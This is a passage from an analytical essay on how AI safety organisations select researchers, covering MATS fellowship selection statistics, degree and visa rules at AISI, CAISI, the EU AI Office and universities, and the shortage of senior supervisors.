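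*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = (0.4 × 0.37) / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.14) ≈ 0.16.

With 70 hires, a true correlation of 0.16 would typically produce a measured one anywhere between −0.08 and 0.38, so the employer couldn't tell it from zero and might dismiss a useful test. The employer would need about 300 hires to have a good chance of detecting the correlation.

MATS didn't select like this employer, though. An AUC of 0.71 means that a rejected applicant outscored an accepted one 29 percent of the time, so many applicants with middling scores got in. If MATS admitted the top tenth of applicants on an overall impression that correlated 0.4 with the coding score, the AUC would be about 0.71. The standard deviation of admitted applicants' scores would then be 0.93 times that of all applicants, and range restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.4 between coding score and performance only to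 0.38.

### Strong in one way, weak in another

Selecting on several kinds of evidence causes a further distortion. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) illustrates it with basketball. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, height didn't predict points scored or a general measure of contribution to wins, even though heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height helps in basketball, but a very tall player can get into the league mostly on height, while a short one has to be exceptional at nearly everything else, so the two advantages roughly cancel.

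Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated admissions based on an entrance test and school grades. In the simulation, the test correlated 0.57 with success among all applicants but only 0.37 among the 20 percent admitted on the two measures combined.

Huber and colleagues argue that if selectors use a worthless test alongside good evidence, people who got in because of the test will be weaker than the others, so the test will correlate negatively with success among those admitted. By this argument, a correlation of zero is a sign that the test works. The sign is weaker if the other evidence was poor, because low scorers who got in on worthless evidence have no other strengths to make up for their scores.

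The invented version of MATS can account for this if we assume that the overall impression correlates 0.5 with mentors' later ratings, which is probably generous. A coding test with a true correlation of 0.17 would then show zero correlation among the people admitted, while one with a true correlation of 0.4 would still show about 0.28. The three real cohorts together give about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05. Under the same assumptions, the test's correlation among all applicants was probably about 0.1 and at most about 0.2. The way MATS selected people could therefore explain the lack of correlation if the test is weak, but probably not if it is good.

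The separate ratings show slight signs of this compensation. The coding score correlated at −0.29 and −0.33 with mission alignment in cohorts 7 and 8. Its correlation with research execution was between −0.04 and −0.09 in all three cohorts. Strong programmers may have got in with less commitment to AI safety.

Mentors' ratings are a rough measure of performance. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation across the four ratings, so a mentor who liked a fellow tended to rate them higher on all four. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so two fellows' ratings may differ only because one mentor is stricter.

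Average ratings have barely changed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives means of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9, although the selection process changed over that time. But a commenter speaking for MATS in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* wrote that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had "consistently increased". Fellows could still have improved if mentors expect more each year, since a better cohort would then get the same marks.

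### The rest of the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports regressions that predict the average rating from many features at once, including the coding score, level of education and counts from a review of each applicant's background. For cohorts 8 and 9, the regressions also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

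These features explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The accompanying text gives the share as below 25 percent in every cohort, but the table shows a higher share in two of them.

Even these figures overstate how well the application predicts performance, because any regression on a small group will fit some of the noise. The models seem to have used five features in cohort 7 and nine in the later two. The last column of this table shows how much the same number of random features would explain on average.

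| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

In cohort 7 the application predicted research performance no better than chance. It did better in cohort 8, the first for which the model included reviewers' scores, and somewhat better in cohort 9. These figures are shaky because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists only 37 fellows for cohort 7 and 58 for cohort 8. But they suggest that an experienced person's reading of an application is more informative than the test score and the education box.

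MATS found no feature, including education, that strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts. Education could still matter, because an applicant with only a bachelor's degree who wins a place over hundreds of doctoral students has probably done something impressive that makes up for the lack of a PhD. The two groups could then perform equally well as fellows even if a PhD helps the average applicant a good deal.

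Publications are an outcome measure that doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows later published. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest feature was, unsurprisingly, the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publication record.

The AUCs likely overstate how well the models predict publication, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. The cohort 8 model covered only 21 people, ten of whom had published. In cohort 9, only 13 of 87 fellows had published after about six months, so that model partly identified people who publish quickly.

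### The take-home and the research-taste test

For summer 2026, MATS replaced most of this with a machine-graded score called the composite. The cohort had no mentor ratings when the analysis appeared, but one stream provided an outside check on the score. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran that stream and gave selected applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that Anthropic had designed.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between composite and take-home scores among the 87 people who finished the take-home, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation of 0.15, but its range also included zero. The mathematics part of the composite had a correlation of −0.17.

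Range restriction is a much more plausible explanation here than it was for the coding test. The composite had decided who reached the last stage, and the stream then picked roughly a hundred people from about 600. MATS's data show how much the first cut matters. The composite's AUC for predicting which empirical-track applicants the mentors would rank was 0.82 across the whole pool but only 0.68 among the finalists. The composite is better at removing people with little chance than at ordering those who remain, though removing them may be all a first screen has to do.

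Some mentors also asked for a test of research taste, the ability to tell a promising research direction from a poor one. Applicants assessed an imaginary project about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 percent of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test, 28 percent of those who met them and 12 percent of those who fell below. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same 393 people. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so using both should work better than using either alone.

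The taste test results are evidence only about selection. The coding test also predicted who got in, with higher AUCs, but did not predict later ratings. The mentors who asked for the taste test presumably read its results, so some of the link between scores and selection may come from mentors following the scores. MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the taste test. They averaged 64.2 points, level with the top tier, but mentors ranked only three of them.

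### Research degrees

Universities have a longer record of picking people for research, and it is not encouraging. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) studied American programmes that train doctors to be researchers, with data on 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes and more detailed records for 593 entrants to two of them. It used machine-learning models to try to predict outcomes from grades, medical admission test scores, the time between college and medical school, and personal characteristics.

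The models failed on every outcome: how long people took, which specialty they chose, whether they ended up in a research workplace and how much of their time they spent on research. By a common rule of thumb, the lowest acceptable AUC is 0.70, and Brass and colleagues judged that none of their models could usefully predict an individual's outcome. In the detailed records, even the admissions committees' overall scores, which reflected interviews and a reading of the whole application, didn't help to predict which students would leave. The number and prestige of a student's PhD papers also didn't predict the kind of workplace they later chose.

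The study included only people who had been admitted, so, as in the basketball example, it may understate how well these signals predict performance among all applicants. The outcomes also partly reflect career preferences. The study counts a brilliant researcher who moves into private practice as a failure and a mediocre one who stays in a university as a success.

A Vanderbilt University scheme for students from under-represented groups came close to removing the selection effect. Between 2007 and 2011, its admissions committee ignored applicants' scores on the GRE, the standard American test for graduate admissions, though the scheme still collected them. The students admitted had scores from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, found no clear link between these scores and the students'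 publications, fellowships or how quickly they finished.

Sealy and colleagues thought their data on 28 people could rule out even mild relationships, which is too strong a claim. Their best estimate was that a quantitative score 20 percentile points higher went with 15 percent more publications, with a plausible range from 5 percent fewer to 39 percent more, and the upper end would be a large effect. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* argues that studies of highly selective programmes can't show how applicants with weaker reasoning skills would do. The Vanderbilt students partly answer that objection, since a few had very low scores and still finished, but the committee had chosen them for strong letters, statements and interviews.

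Only one study here found a useful signal, and it came from recommendation letters. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) covers 280 doctoral students at the University of North Carolina. Test scores, grades, months of earlier research and interview ratings were similar for the most and least productive students, but the ratings referees gave with their letters differed. On a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average), students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers had averaged 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who appeared only as middle authors. Students who published nothing had averaged 1.82, and the gap between them and the most productive group was small enough to be due to chance.

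Referees may predict performance better than interviewers because they have watched the person work for months, but MATS's evidence on this is weaker. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that cohort 9 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average mentor rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one. These differences are small, and MATS recorded only where the referees worked, not how favourable their references were.

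## Where a degree is a formal requirement: governments, universities and work visas

In government, parts of academia and immigration law, a degree can be a formal requirement. An official applying such a rule cannot choose to give degrees less weight, as an employer can after reading the research on selection.

When a degree is a formal requirement, a human resources officer rejects even an outstanding applicant without one before anyone judges their work. When an employer merely prefers graduates, that applicant is at a disadvantage but may still get the job. Many formal requirements allow an equivalent to a degree, but what counts as equivalent varies a great deal. Anthropic's adverts include the phrase "or equivalent experience", and its staff decide what qualifies. American immigration officials follow a fixed rule that counts three years of work as one year of study.

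### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, but it hires researchers much as OpenAI does. According to AISI's *Careers*, applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short written statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews.

The law requires the UK civil service to select people on merit through fair and open competition. Departments publish their criteria and judge applicants against them. In one older research advert, UK AISI gave what it called the full list of selection criteria for the interviews. The required criteria included choosing research problems, writing code efficiently and learning through coaching, but did not include a degree. Another older advert, which the job site Jobijoba reposted, listed a bachelor's or master's in AI only as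 desirable, said a PhD was "not necessary" and accepted equivalent professional experience.

Publishing the criteria gives applicants without degrees limited protection. An interviewer who trusts Oxford graduates more isn't supposed to favour them if the advert doesn't list an Oxford degree. But the people who sift applications still see the university on the CV and may be influenced by it.

The requirements can still be demanding. UK AISI's *Research Scientist CAST Propensity*, a job studying unintended behaviour in models, called for more than three years of quantitative research and strong Python, with a salary of £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In another advert, UK AISI told applicants to treat its list of experience as examples, since it didn't expect one person to have everything. Two of its 2026 adverts, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* and *Misuse Red Team*, combine the research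 engineer and research scientist titles, so an engineer without a PhD applies for the same post as a scientist with one.

AISI's technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance" in their monthly pay, but the employer's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary alone. In one research scientist advert, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offered £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624, so the whole £85,000 must have been base salary. With a £60,000 base and a £25,000 allowance, the contribution would be about £17,400.

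AISI's strictest rules concern nationality, residence and time. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also need security vetting. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires Security Clearance, for which applicants need at least two years in the UK, and a willingness to undergo a higher level of vetting, which usually requires ten years' residence. The core requirements in *Cyber Security researcher*, an AISI advert on Tech Nation's jobs board for foreign tech workers, are four days a week, a two-year stay and some time in the London office. Someone with a machine-learning PhD who moved to the UK last year could therefore fail the vetting rule for a post that a self-taught long-term UK resident could take.

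### Two rules in one American agency

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its degree rules depend on how it classifies each job. The federal government sorts its jobs into numbered series, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, sets minimum qualifications for each series.

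NIST advertised one job assessing how good AI models are at offensive hacking and another evaluating AI models trained on biological data. The jobs are similar and come from the same centre, but one is in the computer science series and the other in the information technology series.

| | Hacking evaluations | Biological AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1550, computer science | 2210, information technology |
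| Degree | Bachelor's with set coursework | None, and a degree can't count towards qualifying |
| Proof | Transcripts, with an official copy before the final offer | Experience shown on the résumé |
| Experience | At least a year of advanced offensive cyber work | At least a year of research on biological AI |
| Clearance | Must already hold a top-secret clearance | Not listed |

OPM's *Computer Science Series, 1550* requires a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a bachelor's in any field with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. At least 15 of those hours must be in mathematics and statistics, including differential and integral calculus. All of this education must come from an institution that is accredited or close to accreditation, so neither online machine learning courses nor a fellowship counts.

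This rule excludes some highly qualified people as well as the self-taught. Among Anthropic's early PhDs, the nine physicists would almost certainly have had the required hours, but the two philosophers might not have, whatever they had learned since.

OPM's general policies allow one narrow exception to a rule like this. An agency may accept someone with exceptional experience if at least two people of professional standing in the field have reviewed that person's accomplishments. NIST's advert doesn't mention this exception, so few people without a degree are likely to try it.

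For the biological job, NIST told applicants that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position". A doctorate in computational biology doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, but the research done for it can count as experience. For the lower of two pay bands, NIST gave "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example of the experience it wanted, and for the higher band, having written a widely used benchmark or model. Most people with such a record have a PhD, so not requiring a degree will probably make only a slight difference to who is hired.

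A federal job's occupational series can determine whether people without degrees can apply, but it doesn't follow the job's research content very closely. In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an "AI Research Scientist" to design evaluations, at $120,579 to $195,200, and classed the job as an IT specialist's, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST classed another CAISI job, helping to write technical guidelines for AI, as a computer scientist's and required the degree.

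The most junior route is stricter about degrees than the senior ones. NIST requires a bachelor's degree for a part-time research associate job in computer science and AI, which is filled through partner universities and pays $20 to $24 an hour. A self-taught researcher without a degree would not qualify for this job but could qualify for the one paying $120,579.

In March 2026 CAISI invited AI experts to register their interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Filling in the form doesn't exempt anyone from the hiring rules, because NIST had already told applicants that the form was separate from a job application. CAISI's research scientist advert also required US citizenship.

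### Federal hiring moves away from degrees

A decades-old US statute bars the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) from setting a minimum education requirement for competitive civil service jobs, except for scientific, technical or professional jobs that it decides can't be done without that education. OPM must put its reasons on the public record. The computer science job series counts as professional, and the information technology series doesn't require a degree.

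Congress went further with the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, which became law on 23 December 2024. Its stated purpose is to replace degree-based hiring with hiring by skills and competencies. In its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress*, OPM committed to requiring education only where the law makes it necessary for doing the job or for a professional licence.

A minority of US federal job series strictly require a degree, but computer science is one of them. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), a regulatory notice, explains that under current standards candidates can qualify through a year of suitable experience, education where the standard allows it, or both. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, overstated the degree requirements two months before the notice, when he told a House committee in March 2026 that the government had "strict degree and tenure requirements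 in almost every job", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions* (2026) reports.

In April 2026 OPM rewrote the information technology standard, the first of 604 it plans to redo. Under OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210*, agencies may not require education or accept it in place of the competencies a job needs. They must assess those competencies instead, for instance with a work sample, a job knowledge test or a structured interview. A professional certification or a record of publications that shows eminence in the field can satisfy the minimum, but a degree by itself can't. Yet in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026), an OPM official said the aim was to make higher education one of several ways to show competence.

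According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Kupor argued for the change by citing the "sheepskin effect", by which he meant employers treating a degree as a proxy for ability. Economists use the same phrase for the jump in pay at graduation. Kupor's example was Edward Coristine, who left Northwestern University, joined the government at 19 and, in his view, is a world-class software developer. One example doesn't show how common such people are. Nextgov/FCW added that, according to earlier press reports, a previous employer had fired Coristine for leaking company secrets. Neither a coding test nor a diploma would reveal a problem like that.

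The biggest trial of the new approach is the US Tech Force, a programme that brings engineers into federal agencies for two years. At its launch in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that candidates needed neither a degree nor a minimum amount of experience. An advert from US Tech Force for senior engineers, which closed in July 2026, shows how selection works without either:

1. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their qualifications.
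2. Those who report meeting the minimum take general online assessments, which last up to about two hours, and must reach a passing score.
3. They then take a 90-minute coding test, again with a passing score.
4. Reviewers check the résumés of those who pass.
5. Interviewers assess the people who remain.
6. Agencies choose from an unranked list, with veterans ahead of others.

Tech Force tests applicants before reading their résumés, so someone with an unpromising résumé can still take the test. Frontier labs normally read résumés first and then decide whom to test. Tech Force applicants must be US citizens or nationals.

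About 35,000 people expressed interest in the programme's roughly 1,000 places, and just under 10,000 had applied by March 2026 (Federal News Network, 2026). By mid-November agencies had hired about 500 engineers, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The tests may have been too hard, but a lack of funding could also explain the shortfall. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, had suggested that Congress set aside money for agencies to hire the fellows, because agency funding was one of the programme's main obstacles. The government hasn't published how many of the 500 lack a degree.

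None of this has yet changed the rule for computer scientists. *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) listed 115 little-used series for merging, including bartending and boat building, but not the computer science series, 1550. OPM plans to publish new standards until September 2027. It had started the first cycle of the wider review by 30 November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). Until OPM reaches series 1550, CAISI can hire computer scientists without degrees only through the exception for exceptional experience.

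### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It recruited its first technology specialists largely as contract agents in function group IV, the top tier of temporary staff. EU staff rules require agents in this group to hold a diploma for at least three years of university study.

For function group IV, the Commission may accept "professional training of an equivalent level" instead of a degree, but only where the interest of the service justifies it. This is much narrower than "or equivalent experience". One tier down, in function group III, someone with a secondary-school diploma that gives access to higher education and three years of appropriate experience qualifies without any such justification. The drafters evidently chose not to let experience replace a degree in the same way in group IV. The wording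 for permanent administrators is almost the same as for group IV.

EU recruiters also generally accept only diplomas that a member state has awarded or recognised, and staff must normally be EU citizens. A Canadian with a doctorate in machine learning can work as a researcher at AISI but would need a special exception to take a comparable job in Brussels.

### Professorships, grants and other university posts

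Universities usually set their own degree rules, and they nearly always ask for a PhD for professorships. One reason is that a doctorate is the standard preparation for running a research programme. Another is that professors supervise and examine doctoral students, and a university could face questions about its standards if it let people without doctorates award them. In AI safety, two recent appointments went to people with PhDs. The University of Toronto made Zhijing Jin an assistant professor in 2025, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a research institute in Germany, recruited Maksym Andriushchenko that year to lead a group on AI safety and alignment.

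Accreditors, the bodies that certify universities, expect lecturers to have studied their subject at a higher level than they teach it. Tennessee State University asks computing lecturers for a master's or doctorate in computing, or one in another subject that included at least 18 graduate semester hours of computing. For some courses it also accepts substantial professional experience, including industry certifications. An experienced engineer without a graduate degree might therefore teach an introductory computing class there, but would have little hope of a professorship.

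People without a PhD often can't lead a grant, even when the funder doesn't ask for the degree, because they can't get the kind of post that grant leaders need. The US National Science Foundation mostly lets universities decide who may be a principal investigator, the person responsible for a funded project, and universities usually restrict this to faculty. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, normally requires the project leader to have a suitable post at an eligible institution.

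Some funders require a doctorate. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award for young faculty does, as do the European Research Council's Starting and Consolidator Grants, which use the date of the PhD to decide whether an applicant is at the right career stage. The council's Advanced Grants, for established researchers, do not require one, because a panel can learn more from ten years of published work than from a diploma.

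Universities also employ research assistants, research engineers and software developers, who often need only a bachelor's degree and sometimes just relevant experience. They can do much of the work on an AI safety project, but a professor normally has to manage the funding.

Private funders in AI safety can fund people directly, without going through a university. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Wentworth, who had a college degree but no PhD, to work alone. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also supported individuals moving into the field. Such funders judge applicants themselves, using the proposal, previous work and often a reference, instead of relying on a university. But a grant to an individual doesn't come with a job title, colleagues or a visa sponsor.

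### Work visas

A lab that doesn't require degrees may still be unable to bring in a foreign hire who lacks one. The main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, covers "specialty occupations", jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field or its equivalent. The worker must also have such a degree or its equivalent.

Federal regulations allow experience to fill the gap. The worker must show three years of specialised training or work for each year of college that is missing:

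| Years of college completed | Experience needed instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 years |
| 1 | 9 years |
| 2 | 6 years |
| 3 | 3 years |

The experience must involve applying the field's specialised knowledge alongside colleagues, supervisors or subordinates who have a degree in the field or the equivalent. The worker also needs some recognition of expertise, such as publications or statements from two recognised authorities. A college official authorised to grant credit for experience can provide an evaluation instead, but the worker has to find a college with a programme for granting such credit.

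The visa also gives employers a reason to ask for degrees in their adverts. If a lab says a job needs no degree, it weakens its claim that the job is a specialty occupation. That may be one reason Anthropic's alignment advert mentions a bachelor's degree.

The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no degree requirement at all. In science, the applicant must have won a major international award or meet at least three of eight criteria:

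- nationally or internationally recognised prizes
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievement
- published material about the applicant
- judging the work of others
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical role at a distinguished organisation
- high pay

Meeting three of the criteria isn't enough, because officials then consider whether the evidence as a whole puts the applicant among the small percentage at the very top of the field. Forum posts fit the criteria badly. An official is unlikely to treat a LessWrong post as a scholarly article, even if many established researchers praised it. This is another reason for newcomers to take Krueger's advice and publish.

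British visas depend less on degrees. The Skilled Worker visa requires a graduate-level job but not a degree. In July 2025 the government raised the standard minimum salary to £41,700, but set a lower minimum of £33,400 for people with a relevant PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

The Global Talent visa suits independent researchers because it doesn't tie them to one employer. Applicants in digital technology need Tech Nation to endorse them as leaders or potential leaders in the field, based on their work and three letters of recommendation. The route for scientists, through bodies such as the Royal Society, requires a PhD or equivalent research experience. The High Potential Individual visa, by contrast, is open only to people with a recent degree from a university on a published list of top foreign universities, and experience can't replace the degree.

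For other EU jobs, the Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified foreigners, can be the easiest route for someone without a degree. Information technology professionals can qualify with three years of relevant experience in the past seven. They would need twelve years of experience for an H-1B.

### One researcher without a degree

Sam, an invented researcher, left school at 18, worked for five years as a software engineer alongside graduates, then spent two years doing AI safety research alone on a private grant. Sam has built a benchmark that two frontier labs use, published a paper at a leading machine-learning conference and reviewed papers for a workshop. In the table, Sam has the citizenship required for each government job and is a foreign applicant for each visa.

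| What Sam tries | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI research engineer | Can compete | Skills tests and interviews, plus UK residence if the post needs clearance |
| CAISI, biological AI | Can compete if the research fits | A year of research on biological AI |
| CAISI, hacking evaluations | Almost certainly rejected | No degree and no clearance |
| US Tech Force | Can compete | General assessments and a coding test |
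| EU AI Office, group IV | Almost certainly rejected | No diploma |
| Professorship | Almost certainly rejected | No PhD |
| University research engineer | Possible | Whether the advert accepts experience |
| H-1B visa | Rejected | Seven years' experience at most, against twelve |
| O-1 visa | Possible | The paper, the reviewing and the benchmark might meet three criteria |
| UK Skilled Worker visa | Likely | A sponsor and a high enough salary |
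| UK Global Talent visa | Possible | Evidence of promise and three strong letters |
| EU Blue Card | Likely | A suitable job offer in information technology |

If Sam had finished two years of a computer science degree before leaving, Sam would need six years of experience and the H-1B case would be close. The five years in industry count, but officials might refuse the two years of research because Sam worked alone, without degree-holding colleagues. A year in a fellowship under a mentor with a doctorate would be much easier to defend.

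A frontier lab in San Francisco could therefore offer Sam a job that Sam couldn't legally start without an O-1 visa. A lab's promise to ignore degrees helps people who need an H-1B much less than it helps citizens. The same lab could hire Sam far more easily in London.

Sam's strengths also count differently with each gatekeeper. The benchmark would be the best item in an application to CAISI's biology team if it tested biological models. It would not help at the AI Office, which would screen Sam out before anyone read about it. An O-1 official would want letters explaining why the benchmark matters, and preferably press coverage of it.

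### Why keep such rules?

One good reason for degree rules is that they treat applicants alike. Under OPM's computer science standard, a bachelor's from Tennessee State counts the same as one from MIT if the coursework meets the requirements. Referrals and interviewers' impressions of someone's potential are less consistent, and referrals tend to favour people from the universities that a lab's staff attended. A rejected applicant can also see which requirement they didn't meet and ask the agency to reconsider.

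A degree is also easy to verify, and the main alternative in federal hiring used to be weak. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* describes how agencies relied heavily on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, particularly after a 2010 reform. In *Trust, but Verify*, OPM admitted that these ratings often didn't match people's real abilities. Applicants can inflate a self-rating more easily than they can fake a transcript, so by Spence's standard even a mediocre degree is a better signal.

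Proper tests answer this objection, but they cost money. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs*, former White House and HR officials say that replacing degree requirements would be expensive and slow, and OPM doesn't expect to finish before fiscal year 2028. OPM requires "validated" assessments, meaning that they relate to the job, but a job-related test may not predict who will do the job well. MATS's coding test, for example, was clearly related to its fellows' work but barely predicted their ratings.

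Some critics worry more about power than ability, because fixed minimum qualifications limit whom a manager or minister can appoint. One critic told Bloomberg Government that officials had to be very careful about where they dropped degree requirements, and that this administration hadn't been. According to the same article, OPM has prepared to reclassify as many as 50,000 civil servants so that the president can fire them more easily. Those plans make fixed hiring rules more important. Others think skills tests also limit favouritism, and governments of both parties have supported them.

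Another argument for requiring a degree is that it makes an official's findings easier to defend. If an AI Office official tells a company that its model is dangerous, the company's lawyers and experts will challenge the finding, and a degree gives them one less thing to attack. I find this the weakest argument for the requirement, because a company can attack a bad evaluation whoever ran it and will struggle to discredit a good one. But ministers and judges often can't assess the evaluation themselves, so they may rely on the evaluator's credentials instead.

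Spence's warning is one argument against requiring a degree, since an agency that rejects everyone without one never learns how those people would have performed. Years of education also predict performance only weakly in ordinary jobs, although a bachelor's in computer science is more relevant to CAISI's work than years of schooling in general.

The rules also do the most harm where talent is scarcest. NIST advertised its hacking evaluation post under a special authority for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", which let it skip the usual ranking of applicants. It still had to turn away anyone without the right coursework. Many skilled hackers learned by breaking into systems for practice and competing in contests, and a semester of integral calculus has little to do with their ability to find vulnerabilities.

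OPM's exception for exceptional experience seems the best answer to both sides. It keeps a fixed rule for nearly everyone, and two qualified people read the work of the rest. If 500 people applied for a CAISI post and 2 percent had no college education, as at MATS, the reviewers would have only ten portfolios to read. An agency could start by mentioning the exception in the advert, though more people without degrees would then apply.

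## Why the bar for newcomers has risen

Reading ten extra portfolios would take two people at an agency a few days. Hiring the wrong person is a much greater burden, and in AI safety it falls mostly on senior researchers. Most employers in the field are free to hire someone without a degree, but few can spare anyone to train them.

### Too few supervisors

The fullest account of the shortage comes from interviews MATS held with employers and funders in late 2025. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, however much money the organisation has. Employers had therefore become extremely selective, looking for people who could set their own research agenda and contribute straight away. MATS has since started a programme for founders and managers, on the grounds that promising ideas now outnumber the people able to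 carry them out.

Scarce supervision raises the bar for newcomers. Suppose an hour spent supervising a good newcomer produces as much research as two hours of the supervisor's own work, and an hour spent on a poor one produces nothing. If the supervisor would otherwise spend that hour on their own research, hiring makes sense when the newcomer is more than 50 percent likely to be good. If the supervisor could instead get 1.5 hours' worth of research by spending the hour helping a colleague, the newcomer has to be more than 75 percent likely to be good.

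Say that one applicant in five is good. Good applicants are three times as likely as the others to have a strong CV, three times as likely to interview well, and fifteen times as likely to earn a trusted colleague's endorsement. If the CV and the interview reveal different things, the chances are:

| What the employer knows | Chance the applicant is good | Enough at 50%? | Enough at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
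| Nothing | 20% | No | No |
| Strong CV | 43% | No | No |
| Strong CV and good interview | 69% | Yes | No |
| Trusted endorsement | 79% | Yes | Yes |

A stranger who could get the job at the lower bar by interviewing well needs someone to vouch for them at the higher one. This would explain why the employers MATS interviewed valued a trusted endorsement more than a good interview. They may overrate endorsements, though, since mentors rated MATS fellows with a referee from the field only slightly higher than the others.

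The bar also rises as more people apply, because an employer filling two places can be choosier with 1,000 applicants than with 100. Applications to MATS nearly doubled between summer 2024 and summer 2026, and MATS accepts a smaller share of them than it used to.

MATS summarised its impressions of the interviews rather than counting answers, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also runs a fellowship, so it benefits if employers believe they need to watch people for months before hiring them. Some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise newcomers but couldn't get approval for new posts.

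Each employer has good reason to be cautious about hiring newcomers, but their combined caution leaves the field short of future supervisors. An organisation that trains a newcomer bears the whole cost and may then lose them to a competitor, so it is better off if someone else does the training. Fellowships partly solve this because outside funders usually pay for them, but most of their mentors are the same overstretched senior researchers who supervise new hires.

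### What employers advertise

Job adverts also suggest that few AI safety roles are open to newcomers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, about four roles, were open to early-career applicants, while 46 percent had a senior title such as director or principal. Anthropic's job board, which the analysis kept separate because most of its roles aren't safety work, had a similar share of early-career roles.

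A role counted as early-career if its title included a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. But only 11 of the 69 adverts stated a minimum number of years, with a median of four. An advert for a "research engineer" with no stated minimum didn't count, even if the employer would have hired a recent graduate.

The count also treats every advert alike, although a fellowship advert can cover dozens of places and a director advert only one. For summer 2026, MATS alone made about thirty times as many offers as there were early-career adverts in the snapshot. But employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so a full list of vacancies would have a smaller share of early-career roles. New researchers would not have applied for some of the senior roles, such as chief of staff.

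A count from a single day can't show that the bar has risen. The nearest earlier comparison is 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), which found relatively few entry-level or senior jobs, and somewhat more senior jobs in 2024 than in early 2023. 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs go on its board, so the two sets of figures may differ only because they were compiled differently. What employers told MATS and the growing competition for fellowships are better evidence of a rise.

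### Since September 2026

Public concern about AI has probably brought in more applicants since then. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in attention to AI risk, which the heads of frontier labs added to by calling for a slowdown. No employer or fellowship seems to have published application numbers for the months since. If many more people did apply, the bar will have risen again, because it takes longer than three months to train experienced supervisors.

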